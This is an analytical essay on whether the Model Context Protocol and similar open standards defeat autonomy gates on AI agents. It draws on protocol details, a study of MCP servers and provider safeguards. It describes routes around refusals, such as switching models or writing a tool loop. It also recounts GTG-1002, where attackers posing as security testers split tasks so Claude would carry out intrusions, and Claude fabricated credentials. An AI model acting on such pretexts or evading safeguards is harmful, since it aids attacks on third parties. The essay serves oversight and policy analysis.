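# Whether open tool standards like the Model Context Protocol make autonomy gates on AI unenforceable

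## Tool calls, autonomy gates and the claim that open standards defeat them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software such as mailboxes, databases, calendars and code repositories. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in November 2024. Before that, a developer who wanted an assistant to read a calendar usually had to write a connector for that specific assistant and calendar. With MCP, the calendar's provider can write one program that works with every application that follows the standard.

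Developers, employers and regulators who want some control over AI systems often rely on autonomy gates, at which someone decides whether a system may have a tool, a permission or time to run unsupervised. If almost any application can connect almost any model to almost any tool, it is not obvious who could still enforce a refusal.

### How a model that produces text comes to act

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it can write an email but cannot send one by itself. To send it, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out and responds to.

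Suppose a user asks an assistant to write to a colleague and move a meeting. The user interacts with a program called the host application, which sends the user's words over the network to a model provider, the company that runs the model. MCP servers are programs that offer tools to the host application in the standard's format. The tool acts on a service behind the server, in this case the user's mailbox.

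The host application first requests a list of tools from each connected server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a formal statement of the arguments it accepts. The host then merges these lists into one registry for the model, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes. The model provider receives the user's request together with the registry, and the model produces a tool call instead of an ordinary reply.

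At this point nothing has happened to the mailbox. The host application intercepts the call, and it can show the draft to the user and wait for a click. If the call goes ahead, the host looks up which server offers the tool and sends a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "sendEmail",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@office.example",
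      "subject": "Thursday's meeting",
      "body": "Could we move it to 3 pm?"
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments and translates the request into the mail service's format. It usually attaches an access token, a revocable credential that lets a program act on the user's account within stated limits. The mail service sends the email or rejects the request. The server returns the result to the host application, which adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then writes either a reply confirming that the email was sent or another tool call. People generally call a model running in this loop an agent.

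*Tools* (2026), the Model Context Protocol's specification page for tool calls, recommends that host applications show the model any error from a tool so that the model can correct itself and retry. The model may therefore receive a service's refusal as text and try to work around it.

| Part | In the email example | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Host application | The assistant program | The user, or an employer or vendor on the user's behalf |
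| Model | The text generator behind the assistant | The model provider, or the user in the case of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download |
| MCP server | The program that offers `sendEmail` | The user, the mail company or an unrelated third party |
| Service | The mailbox | The mail company |

Two features of the exchange are important for gates. First, MCP covers only the link between the host application and the server, not how the host communicates with the model provider or how the server communicates with the mail service. Second, the message contains little information. The metadata block omitted from the example above holds only the protocol version, the host's technical capabilities and normally the host's name and version. None of these fields identifies the model or records whether a person approved the call. The server does not receive the conversation either,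 as Mikelionis explains in *What Is an MCP Server?* (2026), a guide from a vendor of web data, although the model may copy parts of it into the arguments.

A local server runs on the user's machine, where the host application typically starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. The standard example is a server that reads and writes the user's files. A remote server runs on someone else's computers, takes requests over the web and usually serves many users at once. An email server could be either a small program that the user downloads and gives a token, or a server that the mail company operates. Somebody other than the user decides what a remote server will do, but the user can replace or rewrite a local one, so any refusal has to come from elsewhere.

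### From one company's format to a shared standard

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the Model Context Protocol at Anthropic, which released it with software development kits (SDKs), libraries that handle the protocol's messages for programmers. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google announced support in April, so assistants from competing companies could use the same servers. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The reason, according to the protocol's blog, was to make its governance vendor-neutral. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg joined as members, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT. Soria Parra still leads the maintenance, but Anthropic can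 no longer treat the standard as its own product.

The maintainers published the fifth version of the specification on 28 July 2026. Earlier versions let a server open a session with each client and tie later requests to it. The new version drops sessions, so each request contains everything a server needs to answer it. A smaller change, more relevant to gates, requires requests to remote servers to name the tool in the header of the web request. A gateway, a program placed between host applications and servers, can use that header to authorize calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For example, it can block `sendEmail` without parsing the email. Messages to local servers do not travel over the web and have no such header.

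MCP usage has grown quickly. On the day of the July release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put SDK downloads at more than 400 million a month, while the protocol's own announcement gave close to half a billion. Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026) reported that Anthropic's figure had risen to more than 700 million by late November, from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a more relevant measure here. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) put calls by ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level, but did not give the January level.

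In early December, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), a third-party catalogue that draws mainly on the official registry, listed 78,140 servers and had install counts for 24,806 of them. Ten listings accounted for about 65% of those installs over thirty days. I would not rely heavily on one catalogue, but these figures suggest that the number of servers makes a gate harder to keep, while the concentration of installs makes it easier.

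A rule that applied to ten publishers would cover most of the measured installs, but anyone who wanted to avoid it could still choose from tens of thousands of alternatives.

### What an autonomy gate decides

A gate can control whether an assistant gets a tool, which actions it may take with that tool, and how many steps it can take before a person has to approve. In the email example, a gate can determine whether the assistant gets `sendEmail` at all, whether it may write only to colleagues, and whether a person must approve each email, each batch, or none.

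A system's tools and permissions determine its affordances, meaning what it is able to do. Its configuration determines how independently it does those things. An assistant that drafts an email and waits for the user has the same tool as one that answers a full inbox overnight, and the difference may be a single setting in the host application. Removing a tool is therefore a crude way to limit autonomy, and changing a setting can greatly increase autonomy without adding any tool.

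MCP's designers left this setting to the application. Tools are "model-controlled" in the specification, meaning the model can find and invoke them without the user choosing each one. The maintainers recommend that a person should always be able to deny a call, but do not require this. The Model Context Protocol's *server concepts* guide lists controls that an application may offer: a display for choosing which tools are available, approval dialogs for individual calls, settings that approve safe operations in advance, and a log. The host application implements these controls, and its developer can leave any of them out.

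The number of unsupervised steps is the hardest of these things to see from outside. A mail company can count the emails an assistant sends, but it cannot tell from the calls whether anyone was supervising the assistant. A server can ask for confirmation in the middle of a call, as the booking server in the guide's travel example does before it books the flights and hotel. But the host application collects the answer and sends it on, so the server's operator has to trust the host to have gotten it from a person.

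Counting calls is also becoming a poorer measure of supervision, because one approved call can now cover a long stretch of work. Under the Tasks extension, a server can answer a call with a handle for a long-running job, and the host application checks on the job later. The server decides when a call becomes such a job, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate notice. Anthropic made Tasks generally available in Claude in November 2026, according to Faisal.

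### The argument that open standards defeat the gates

The case for unenforceability runs as follows.

1. An autonomy gate is enforceable only if its keeper's refusal still stands when the user tries another route to the same affordance.
2. An open tool standard lets any host application connect any model to any server that follows the standard, and nobody has to give permission for the connection.
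3. The standard imposes no binding gate of its own, because it leaves approval to each host application.
4. So a user whom one host application, model provider or server refuses can switch to another and obtain the same affordance at little cost.
5. Therefore no keeper's refusal stands, and autonomy gates on AI systems are unenforceable.

The claims about the protocol itself are fairly easy to accept. The SDKs are public, and no third party decides which applications can take part in the exchange. The collaboration company Miro (2026) reported that 15 AI clients had connected to its single server within about seven months of launch, including Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini Enterprise. A Miro customer who finds one assistant too restrictive can switch to another that also works with their boards.

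It is doubtful that a shared way of connecting to tools gives every AI application the same affordances. MCP gives an application a common format for requests but not an account, and a server may offer different tools to different callers according to their credentials. Someone who switches assistants still needs the mail company to accept a token. What an assistant can do with a tool also depends on its model. If the provider of a very capable model turns a user away, the user may find a weaker model that can reach the same mailbox, but it will do less with it. That matters little for sending a thousand identical emails, which takes very little capability, but much more for finding a flaw in a bank's software.

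It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the standard. Programmers were connecting models to tools before MCP's release in November 2024, and some of the routes around a refusal already existed then. The argument holds only if the standard made those routes much easier to use or more common, rather than just giving them a shared format.

Skeptics of the argument can argue that the gate moves to the tool providers instead of disappearing. Whichever host application and model a user chooses, a request to use a mailbox reaches the company that keeps the mailbox, and that company can decline it. On this view, an open standard shifts power from the makers of models and applications to the owners of services. Miro's figures lend this some support, because the company could count the calls to its server and break its usage down by client. Claude's desktop and coding applications made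 up 65% of that usage in August 2026.

The rival claim, that tool providers can enforce the gate instead, also has gaps. "Tool provider" covers both the server's developer and the owner of the service behind it, who are often different people. A stranger's server may reach a mailbox through the user's ordinary credentials, in which case the mail company may not know that an AI system is involved. A local server that edits files on the user's laptop has no outside owner who could refuse an action. A service that can refuse an action may still have no information about how much supervision the agent had, so even moving the gate entirely to services would leave part of its purpose unmet.

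### The enforceability test

Both claims are about gates in general, but the answer probably varies from gate to gate, so it is more useful to ask the same three questions about each one. Below, a "grant" means giving an AI system a tool, a permission or a period of unsupervised running time.

- Can the gate's keeper see the grant?
- Can the keeper refuse it?
- Does the refusal hold when the user tries another route?

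Suppose an employer sets up an office assistant that may draft emails but not send them. The employer controls the application, so it can see the setting and refuse to change it. An employee who is content to press "send" personally will keep to this restriction, but one who connects a private assistant to the work mailbox may get around it unless the mail service blocks that connection.

If the mail company caps the number of emails an account may send in an hour, it can enforce the cap because it sees every email and can refuse the next one. Switching assistants does not get the user around the cap, because every assistant sends from the same account. The user could open accounts elsewhere, but the emails would then come from a different address. This gate works well as a limit on sending, but it fails as a limit on how long an assistant runs unsupervised, because the company cannot see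 whether a person approved anything.

Whether a gate holds therefore depends on both the object and the user. The question of whether other routes exist rarely has a yes or no answer. Answering it requires naming the route and what the user would need to take it: a different application, some programming skill, a weaker model, a new account, or a willingness to break the law.

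## What the open standard changed and what was possible before it

Programmers were giving models tools at least two years before Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and by mid-2023 OpenAI was selling a feature that let them do so without any review of the tools. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* expresses a common view of the protocol as a sum: an AI chatbot plus MCP equals an AI agent. That view is mistaken, because the lack of a standard was not a gate that MCP removed.

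### Tools for a model that only writes text

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave PaLM, a Google language model, access to Wikipedia without altering the model. The researchers wrote six worked examples by hand for a question-answering test and three for a fact-checking test. Each example alternates between notes on the problem and actions in a fixed notation. `search[entity]` fetches the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup[string]` finds the next sentence containing a phrase, and `finish[answer]` ends the task. Given a new question, the model continued the pattern. The researchers' software ran each action the model wrote and added the result to the text, and the model then wrote the next step.

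Access to Wikipedia did not always help. The model got 27.4% of the multi-step questions right with it, against 28.7% when it answered directly, though its fact-checking accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.9%. The method did much better in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where prompts with only one or two examples beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points.

The same trick works for the email assistant. The prompt holds the user's request and one extra instruction: to send an email, write `SEND[address|subject|body]`. A short script does the rest:

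```python
while True:
    text = model(prompt)
    call = re.search(r"SEND\[(.+?)\|(.+?)\|(.+?)\]", text, re.S)
    if not call:
        break
    result = mailbox.send(*call.groups())
    prompt += text + "\nResult: " + result + "\n"
print(text)
```

A working version needs a few additions, such as stopping the model after each action, because it might otherwise continue and invent the result. But the script doesn't depend on a tool feature, since `model` can be any function that takes text and returns text. A provider therefore can't prevent this by not offering a tool feature or by withdrawing one. It would have to recognize the tool use in ordinary text and refuse to answer. With an open-weight model, there is no provider that could refuse.

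A provider's tool feature mainly adds reliability. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) retested the method and concluded that its success came mostly from worked examples that closely resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could worsen its results. This finding is about how well models plan, and the script will still run any well-formed action the model writes. But it suggests that a user without the tool feature should expect more failures on long tasks, although current models probably keep to a stated format much better than the ones tested.

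Training can also close some of the gap. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful transcripts, and the 8-billion-parameter version beat the 62-billion-parameter version under every prompting method they tested. Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power could do something similar.

Programmers soon no longer had to write the loop themselves. LangChain, an open-source library that Harrison Chase released in October 2022, packaged it with ready-made connectors to search engines, databases and other services. It worked with models from several providers, so a programmer could already change the model behind an agent and keep the tools, as long as the tools were written for LangChain.

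### A reviewed store and an unreviewed feature

The clearest example of a gate on tools before MCP is the plugin store for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced the first plugins on 23 March. A company such as Expedia or Slack wrote a description of its web interface, OpenAI reviewed the plugin, and users picked from the approved ones. OpenAI also ran the software that carried out the model's calls to the plugins. It initially gave developers and users access through a waitlist.

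*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes the control OpenAI had over ChatGPT plugins. Every exchange between a user and a plugin passed through ChatGPT, apart from a few steps such as logging in. OpenAI required plugins to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data, limited each one to its own web domain, and said it would remove plugins that changed after review. It also restricted its own tools. Its browser plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran programs without internet access.

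In practice, OpenAI's review of plugins was weaker than its rules. Iqbal and colleagues downloaded the descriptions of the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, looked for ones that could harm users, and tried the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. They called the review process "frail" and said developers' accounts suggested that OpenAI did not fully enforce its restrictions. Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI approved a description of a program that ran on the developer's servers. In *Plugin review status is causing lots of confusion*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, participants complained that a plugin lost its verified status whenever its developer resubmitted it. One suggested that OpenAI keep offering the approved version in the meantime, but another replied that this would not work because developers could change the code on their own servers at any time.

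The store also covered only ChatGPT. On 13 June 2023, less than three months after the launch, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a feature for programmers building their own applications on its models. The programmer describes functions, and the model can reply with a tool call for the programmer's code to carry out. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model turns a request to email a friend about coffee into a call to `send_email`. In the blog post *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, the programmer Simon Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

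OpenAI did not review these functions. It advised programmers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or buying something, but left the decision to them. So from June 2023, 17 months before MCP, a company that did not want to submit its tool to the store could hire a programmer to connect the same tool to the same model.

### What 500 adapters and 60 implementations mean for a gate

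If 10 AI applications each need to work with 50 services and there is no shared format, every pair needs its own adapter, for a total of 500. With a shared format, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 60. More generally, for *M* applications and *N* services, the number of pieces to build falls from *M* × *N* to *M* + *N*. Adding an eleventh application then takes one implementation instead of 50 new adapters.

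Developers would have written fewer than 500 adapters without the standard, because not every pair would have justified the work. If only one pair in five had enough users, the total would have been 100. ChatGPT's plugins already used OpenAPI, an existing standard for describing web interfaces, so developers could reuse some of their work. For a single application and a single service, the new standard increases the number of implementations from one to two.

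That last case is the relevant one for someone who wants to get around a gate. Connecting one assistant to one mailbox took one adapter, not 500, and a competent programmer could write it in 2023 with function calling or a script like the one above. MCP lets this person use a server that somebody else has already written and that works with the application they already have. Getting around a refusal was therefore possible before the standard, but it required programming skill, and now it often requires only installing something.

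MCP let Claude users with a suitable host application connect to Google Calendar months before Anthropic offered its own calendar tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a developer published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 5 December 2024. Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude's web application in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August.

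Portability is the strongest support for the argument that open standards make autonomy gates unenforceable. Before, users who moved from ChatGPT to another assistant had to find or write new connections to replace their plugins. An open standard lets users keep many of their connections when they switch, so a user who dislikes one company's restrictions now loses much less by leaving.

MCP did not change what services can demand, and application companies can still add their own reviews of tools, as OpenAI has done. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025) describes the protocol's original purpose as very narrow, connecting Claude's desktop application to local files and simple tools. That may explain why the protocol has no review step of its own, since people often need nobody else's permission to use tools on their own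 computers.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* sets out the rules for a public plugin directory that accepts MCP servers and serves both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers must verify their identity and submit test prompts, and OpenAI may remove any plugin at any time without notice. OpenAI also periodically fetches each server's list of tools and holds back new or changed tools until they pass automated checks. This is stricter than the 2023 store in at least one respect, because checking a changed tool description no longer depends on the developer resubmitting it.

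The old weakness remains, however, because OpenAI stores the tool's definition and not the server's code. A developer can change what a tool does without changing its description, and the change takes effect at once. For private use, OpenAI tells developers to skip the directory and connect their server directly. The store and the unreviewed connection both still exist, as they did in June 2023, but they now use the same format.

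### What developers have published since

Historical evidence can show that something was possible but not how many people did it. Stein's March 2026 study is the most useful evidence on how many did. Stein counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

Stein found most of the servers by searching GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred (bookmarked). Others came from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. This gave 73,338 candidates. He then removed duplicates, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 discard entries that were not servers, and dropped servers without clearly described tools.

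The same model then sorted each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also classified each server by whether it gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's interface, or an unconstrained one. Stein calls tools for unconstrained environments general-purpose, and the main examples are web browsers and command lines. He measured popularity by download counts from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages.

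| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from companies' own servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

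*How are AI Agents used?*, a summary on the UK AI Security Institute's website, gives slightly different values for some of these, but the trends go in the same direction. For instance, its action series starts at 24%, and it counts 46 payment servers in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later.

Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, but people install them much more often than that share suggests. The growth came mostly from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers with some ability to act. This is a problem for anyone who wants to approve tools one at a time, because a browser can replace many narrower tools they have refused.

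Payment servers multiplied about 34 times while the total number of tools multiplied about 36 times, from 4,888 in January 2025, so payments grew roughly in line with everything else. Stein does find that consequential financial occupations have more action tools than the general pattern predicts, but that pattern is loose, since the stakes of an occupation explain only about 3% of the variation in how many tools it has. The type of payment is a better reason for concern than the growth. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

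Most tools have more ordinary uses. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. In high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to cover the less risky parts of the job. For example, medical servers process images but do not authorize prescriptions. About half of the downloads Stein could locate came from the United States, about 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China, although PyPI's users are mostly Western.

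### How far the companies' own servers dominate

Stein marked a server as official if a registered company such as PayPal, Stripe or GitHub had published it. Official servers provide just under 5% of the tools (8,469) but account for about 58% of downloads (45 million of 78 million). The top 13 servers on npm account for 79% of downloads there, and the top 13 on PyPI account for 43%. The December catalogue showed a similar concentration.

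This is good news for gates kept by service owners, but less than the 58% suggests. A company that publishes a server for its own service can refuse calls to it, but some of the most popular official servers reach services that their publishers don't own. For example, Microsoft publishes a server for Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, and agents can use it to visit other people's websites. A rule binding on Microsoft could make it change or remove that server, but would not give a bank any more control over requests to its website.

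The download figures also do not show whether an agent ever called a tool after it was installed. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about a fifth, to download counts. The counts leave out remote servers and the connectors built into chatbots, and the study cannot cover tools that companies keep private. Developers trying things out are probably overrepresented, since an office worker who connects a calendar in ChatGPT downloads nothing.

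The way downloads were counted also makes the shares less reliable. Downloads are recorded for whole servers, and Stein counted each download once for every tool on the server. If a server bundles one tool that reads files with four that change them, each download adds one to perception and four to action. Because downloads are concentrated on a few servers, the share of action tools could move substantially because one or two large packages became popular, or because the model misclassified one of them.

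Stein checked the classifications by having fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning label samples of 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers. On direct effect, they agreed with the model in 81% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 83% on payments, with a kappa of 0.42, and 72% on generality, with a kappa of 0.3, which is considered fair. The rise of 38 percentage points in action tools is therefore quite believable, because it depends on the label with the highest kappa. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the 9-point rise in general-purpose tools, which depends on the label with the lowest.

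Later counts are hard to compare with Stein's. The December catalogue listed 78,140 servers, about four times as many as his final dataset but close to the 73,338 candidates he had before filtering. The number of public servers may have grown a lot, but the two totals alone are not enough to establish that.

### Tools that AI systems help to write

Coding agents increasingly help write adapters, though the arithmetic of adapters assumes that people write them. Stein searched each repository's history for traces of coding agents, such as a line crediting one as co-author, a configuration file for one, or a change submitted from a known bot account. Counting only traces from a repository's first month, he found them for 28% of servers and 36% of tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

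A server counted as "AI-assisted" if it had a single trace of AI use, so the label covers everything from a minor correction to a server that an agent wrote entirely. The method also misses any help that left no trace. Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 repositories, and it flagged 85, of which his method had caught only 24. The two need not agree, because his method looked at development history instead of documentation, but 28% is more likely to be too low than too high.

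Coding agents weaken the premise that the standard is what makes autonomy gates unenforceable. If an agent can write a connector in a few minutes, needing a separate one for each pair of AI application and service is not much of an obstacle, and people could get around a refusal without any shared format. Withdrawing MCP would then restore less of the old difficulty of connecting tools than it would have in 2024. The service's own checks would be unaffected.

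### A monitoring trial with financial authorities

Stein's payment figures came from a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The project aimed to learn early which financial actions developers were making available to agents, so that officials could decide whom to interview and what usage data to request. Stein gives the example of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A server for a Coinbase wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official one followed in April. Coinbase did not announce its agent wallet on its website until the middle of the year, and such wallets had not yet appeared in surveys of regulated firms.

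The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in *Financial Stability in Focus* that it intended to expand its monitoring of AI risks, including those from agents. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was working with other countries' authorities to study how agents might affect trading.

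Under the enforceability test, such monitoring makes the grant partly visible. It shows which tools exist and roughly how popular they are, but not which agents have them, on whose accounts, or with how much supervision. It doesn't let the Bank refuse anything, though it could help a regulator decide where a gate would be worth having. Stein reports no regulatory decision based on the results. He expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed, because those tools may never appear in a public repository.

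## What a model provider can see and refuse

Unlike a regulator who monitors public repositories, a model provider can see which tools a particular agent has. The agent also has to go back to the provider before every step, so the provider can stop it halfway through a task. But most of what the provider knows about the tools is text its customer wrote.

### What arrives with each request

Suppose the developer of the email assistant pays for access to a model through the provider's API, the interface that other companies' programs use to send requests to the model. The first request contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the list of tools. The model retains nothing between requests, so the second one repeats all of this and adds the call to `sendEmail` and its result. After fifty steps, the provider has a transcript of fifty calls, their results and whatever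 the model wrote in between.

If an assistant sends forty emails, the mail company sees only the calls. The model provider can also see whether the user asked for forty invitations to a retirement party or forty messages that appear to come from a bank.

The provider cannot tell whether a tool does what its description claims. The developer chooses the tool's name and description, and the developer's software sends back the result as text. A live system and a practice copy could return the same text. This matters in security work, where the same action may be a crime or a paid test depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it, and nothing in the request proves that the owner did.

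The provider also doesn't see whether a person approves each step. A host application that waits for a click sends its requests in the same format as one that runs every call immediately. Timing gives some evidence, since nobody is reading the calls first if results come back within a second, hundreds of times in a row. Slower results don't show that a person is checking, because a program can pause for half a minute before each call, as a careful person might.

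A model provider also cannot see related work done elsewhere. If a user splits a task between two companies' models, neither company will see the other half. Splitting it between two accounts with the same company is riskier for the user, because the company could connect the accounts if it looked.

A developer may also be unable to see requests to its own models if another company processes them. Customers can use OpenAI's models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. OpenAI's *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock* explains that Amazon then processes the requests and customers manage access through their Amazon accounts. Amazon is therefore the company best placed to read or refuse a request.

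### Tools the provider runs and tools the customer runs

Providers also sell tools that run on their own computers, such as web search or a sandbox where the model can execute code. The provider wrote these tools, so it does not have to rely on someone else's description of what they do. It can check a call after the model writes it and before it runs, and it can limit the tool itself. In 2023, OpenAI gave its code interpreter no internet access, so no prompt could make that tool send an email.

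Remote MCP connectors are an intermediate case. The customer gives the provider the address of an MCP server, and usually an access token, and the provider's software, rather than the host application, makes the calls. The provider knows the server's address, which is harder to disguise than a tool's name, and can refuse to connect. It still cannot see what the server does with a call.

| | Hosted search or code execution | Remote MCP connector | Tool the customer runs |
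|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the call | The provider | An outside server that the provider contacts | The customer's software |
| What the provider learns | The action and its real result | The server's address, the call and the answer | The call and whatever text comes back |
| What the provider can refuse | The tool or a single action | The server, a tool or a single call | Only the model's next reply |
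| Cheapest way around a refusal | Run a similar tool oneself | Connect to the same server from one's own host application | Use another model |

The first two kinds of refusal are easy to avoid. A programmer who finds the hosted sandbox too restrictive can let the same model control a command line on a rented computer. When the customer runs the tools, the provider controls only the model, and withholding the tool feature doesn't help much because a model can write its calls in ordinary text. The provider therefore has more power when it decides who gets a model, which version they get, and when they lose it.

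### Deciding who gets which model

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organizations that use its API. To unlock some of its most advanced models, an organization must have someone submit a government-issued ID, and one ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes a later ban harder to evade, because the banned customer needs another person's ID as well as a new email address.

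An identity check shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's AI API keys from the company's software vendors. A provider uses these keys to identify its customers. The extortionists used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and requests made with it would have looked like the company's own.

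A provider can also give different customers different versions of a model. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. So two customers can connect Astra to identical MCP servers and be able to do different things with them. A customer with the public version can't remove the restriction by switching host applications, because it comes with the model.

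Providers also hold models back depending on how customers access them. Customers who used Codex with an API key got some new models later than subscribers did, according to OpenAI's *Codex manual*. Such a delay gives a company some time to watch a new model in its own application before others build on it, although OpenAI may have had purely commercial reasons.

Some evidence suggests that restricting the strongest models works. Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only case involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was distillation, or training another model on their outputs. Anthropic credits these models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. It is hard to know how much the safeguards explain the lack of other cases, since the models were available for only part of the period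 and the report would not include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

The same report shows the limits of restricting only the top tier. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which Anthropic sells more widely, and in one case took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

### Reading the traffic and banning accounts

Providers run programs called classifiers that score conversations for signs of prohibited use. Some classifiers read the text, and others, called probes, read the model's internal activity while the model processes it. A high score can block a reply or trigger a review of the account by a human investigator.

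Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic notes that it included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the total number of bans was higher. After the analysis, it updated its classifiers to look for the behavior of the highest-risk users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists partner organizations and public information among its sources, so some leads come from outside the traffic.

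A classifier alone is a poor basis for bans because attackers are rare. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a serious attacker, and the classifier wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag about 100 honest customers and at most one attacker. Many of the honest ones would probably be security professionals, whose work resembles an attack. The provider can reasonably block a single reply on a flag alone, since an honest customer loses only that reply. Banning an account requires an investigation, which takes time.

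Usage terms give the provider a contractual ground for acting, even against conduct that is hard to recognize in the traffic, but they don't help it detect violations. When OpenAI accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of breaking its terms, it cited Musk's own admission under oath as evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that he was being cross-examined about distillation. Requests that collect training data can look like ordinary requests, so a provider may need a court or a whistleblower to learn what a customer did with the answers.

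### GTG-1002

The best-documented test of these instruments is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

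The group had built a program that took a target from a human operator, divided the work into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude. MCP servers connected Claude to the tools, including a command line on separate machines, a web browser and standard security testing programs. Nearly all of these tools were openly available, and the group's contribution was to integrate them.

MCP probably did not make this possible. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and needed the most human effort. People who could build it could presumably also have written their own adapters, so the standard mostly saved them time. Anthropic (2025) had already described a criminal who used MCP to analyze stolen data. Using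 MCP did not hide the tool calls from Anthropic, because Claude wrote them.

Anthropic's difficulty was in interpreting what it saw. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be employees of security firms who were testing defenses. Claude accepted this, and had no way to ask the owners of the systems. What eventually triggered detection was the sustained activity. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" in a shorter post about the campaign and corrected it the next day.)

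Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. So a provider can sometimes work out afterwards how little supervision an agent had. It can also learn about the supervisors. Klein said the usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

The attackers kept their own autonomy gate. By Anthropic's count, a person made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Operators reviewed the work partly because Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery.

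Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had stolen credentials and private data from some of its targets, and there were signs that it had passed its access on to other teams. The bans could not undo this, because stolen credentials work without Claude.

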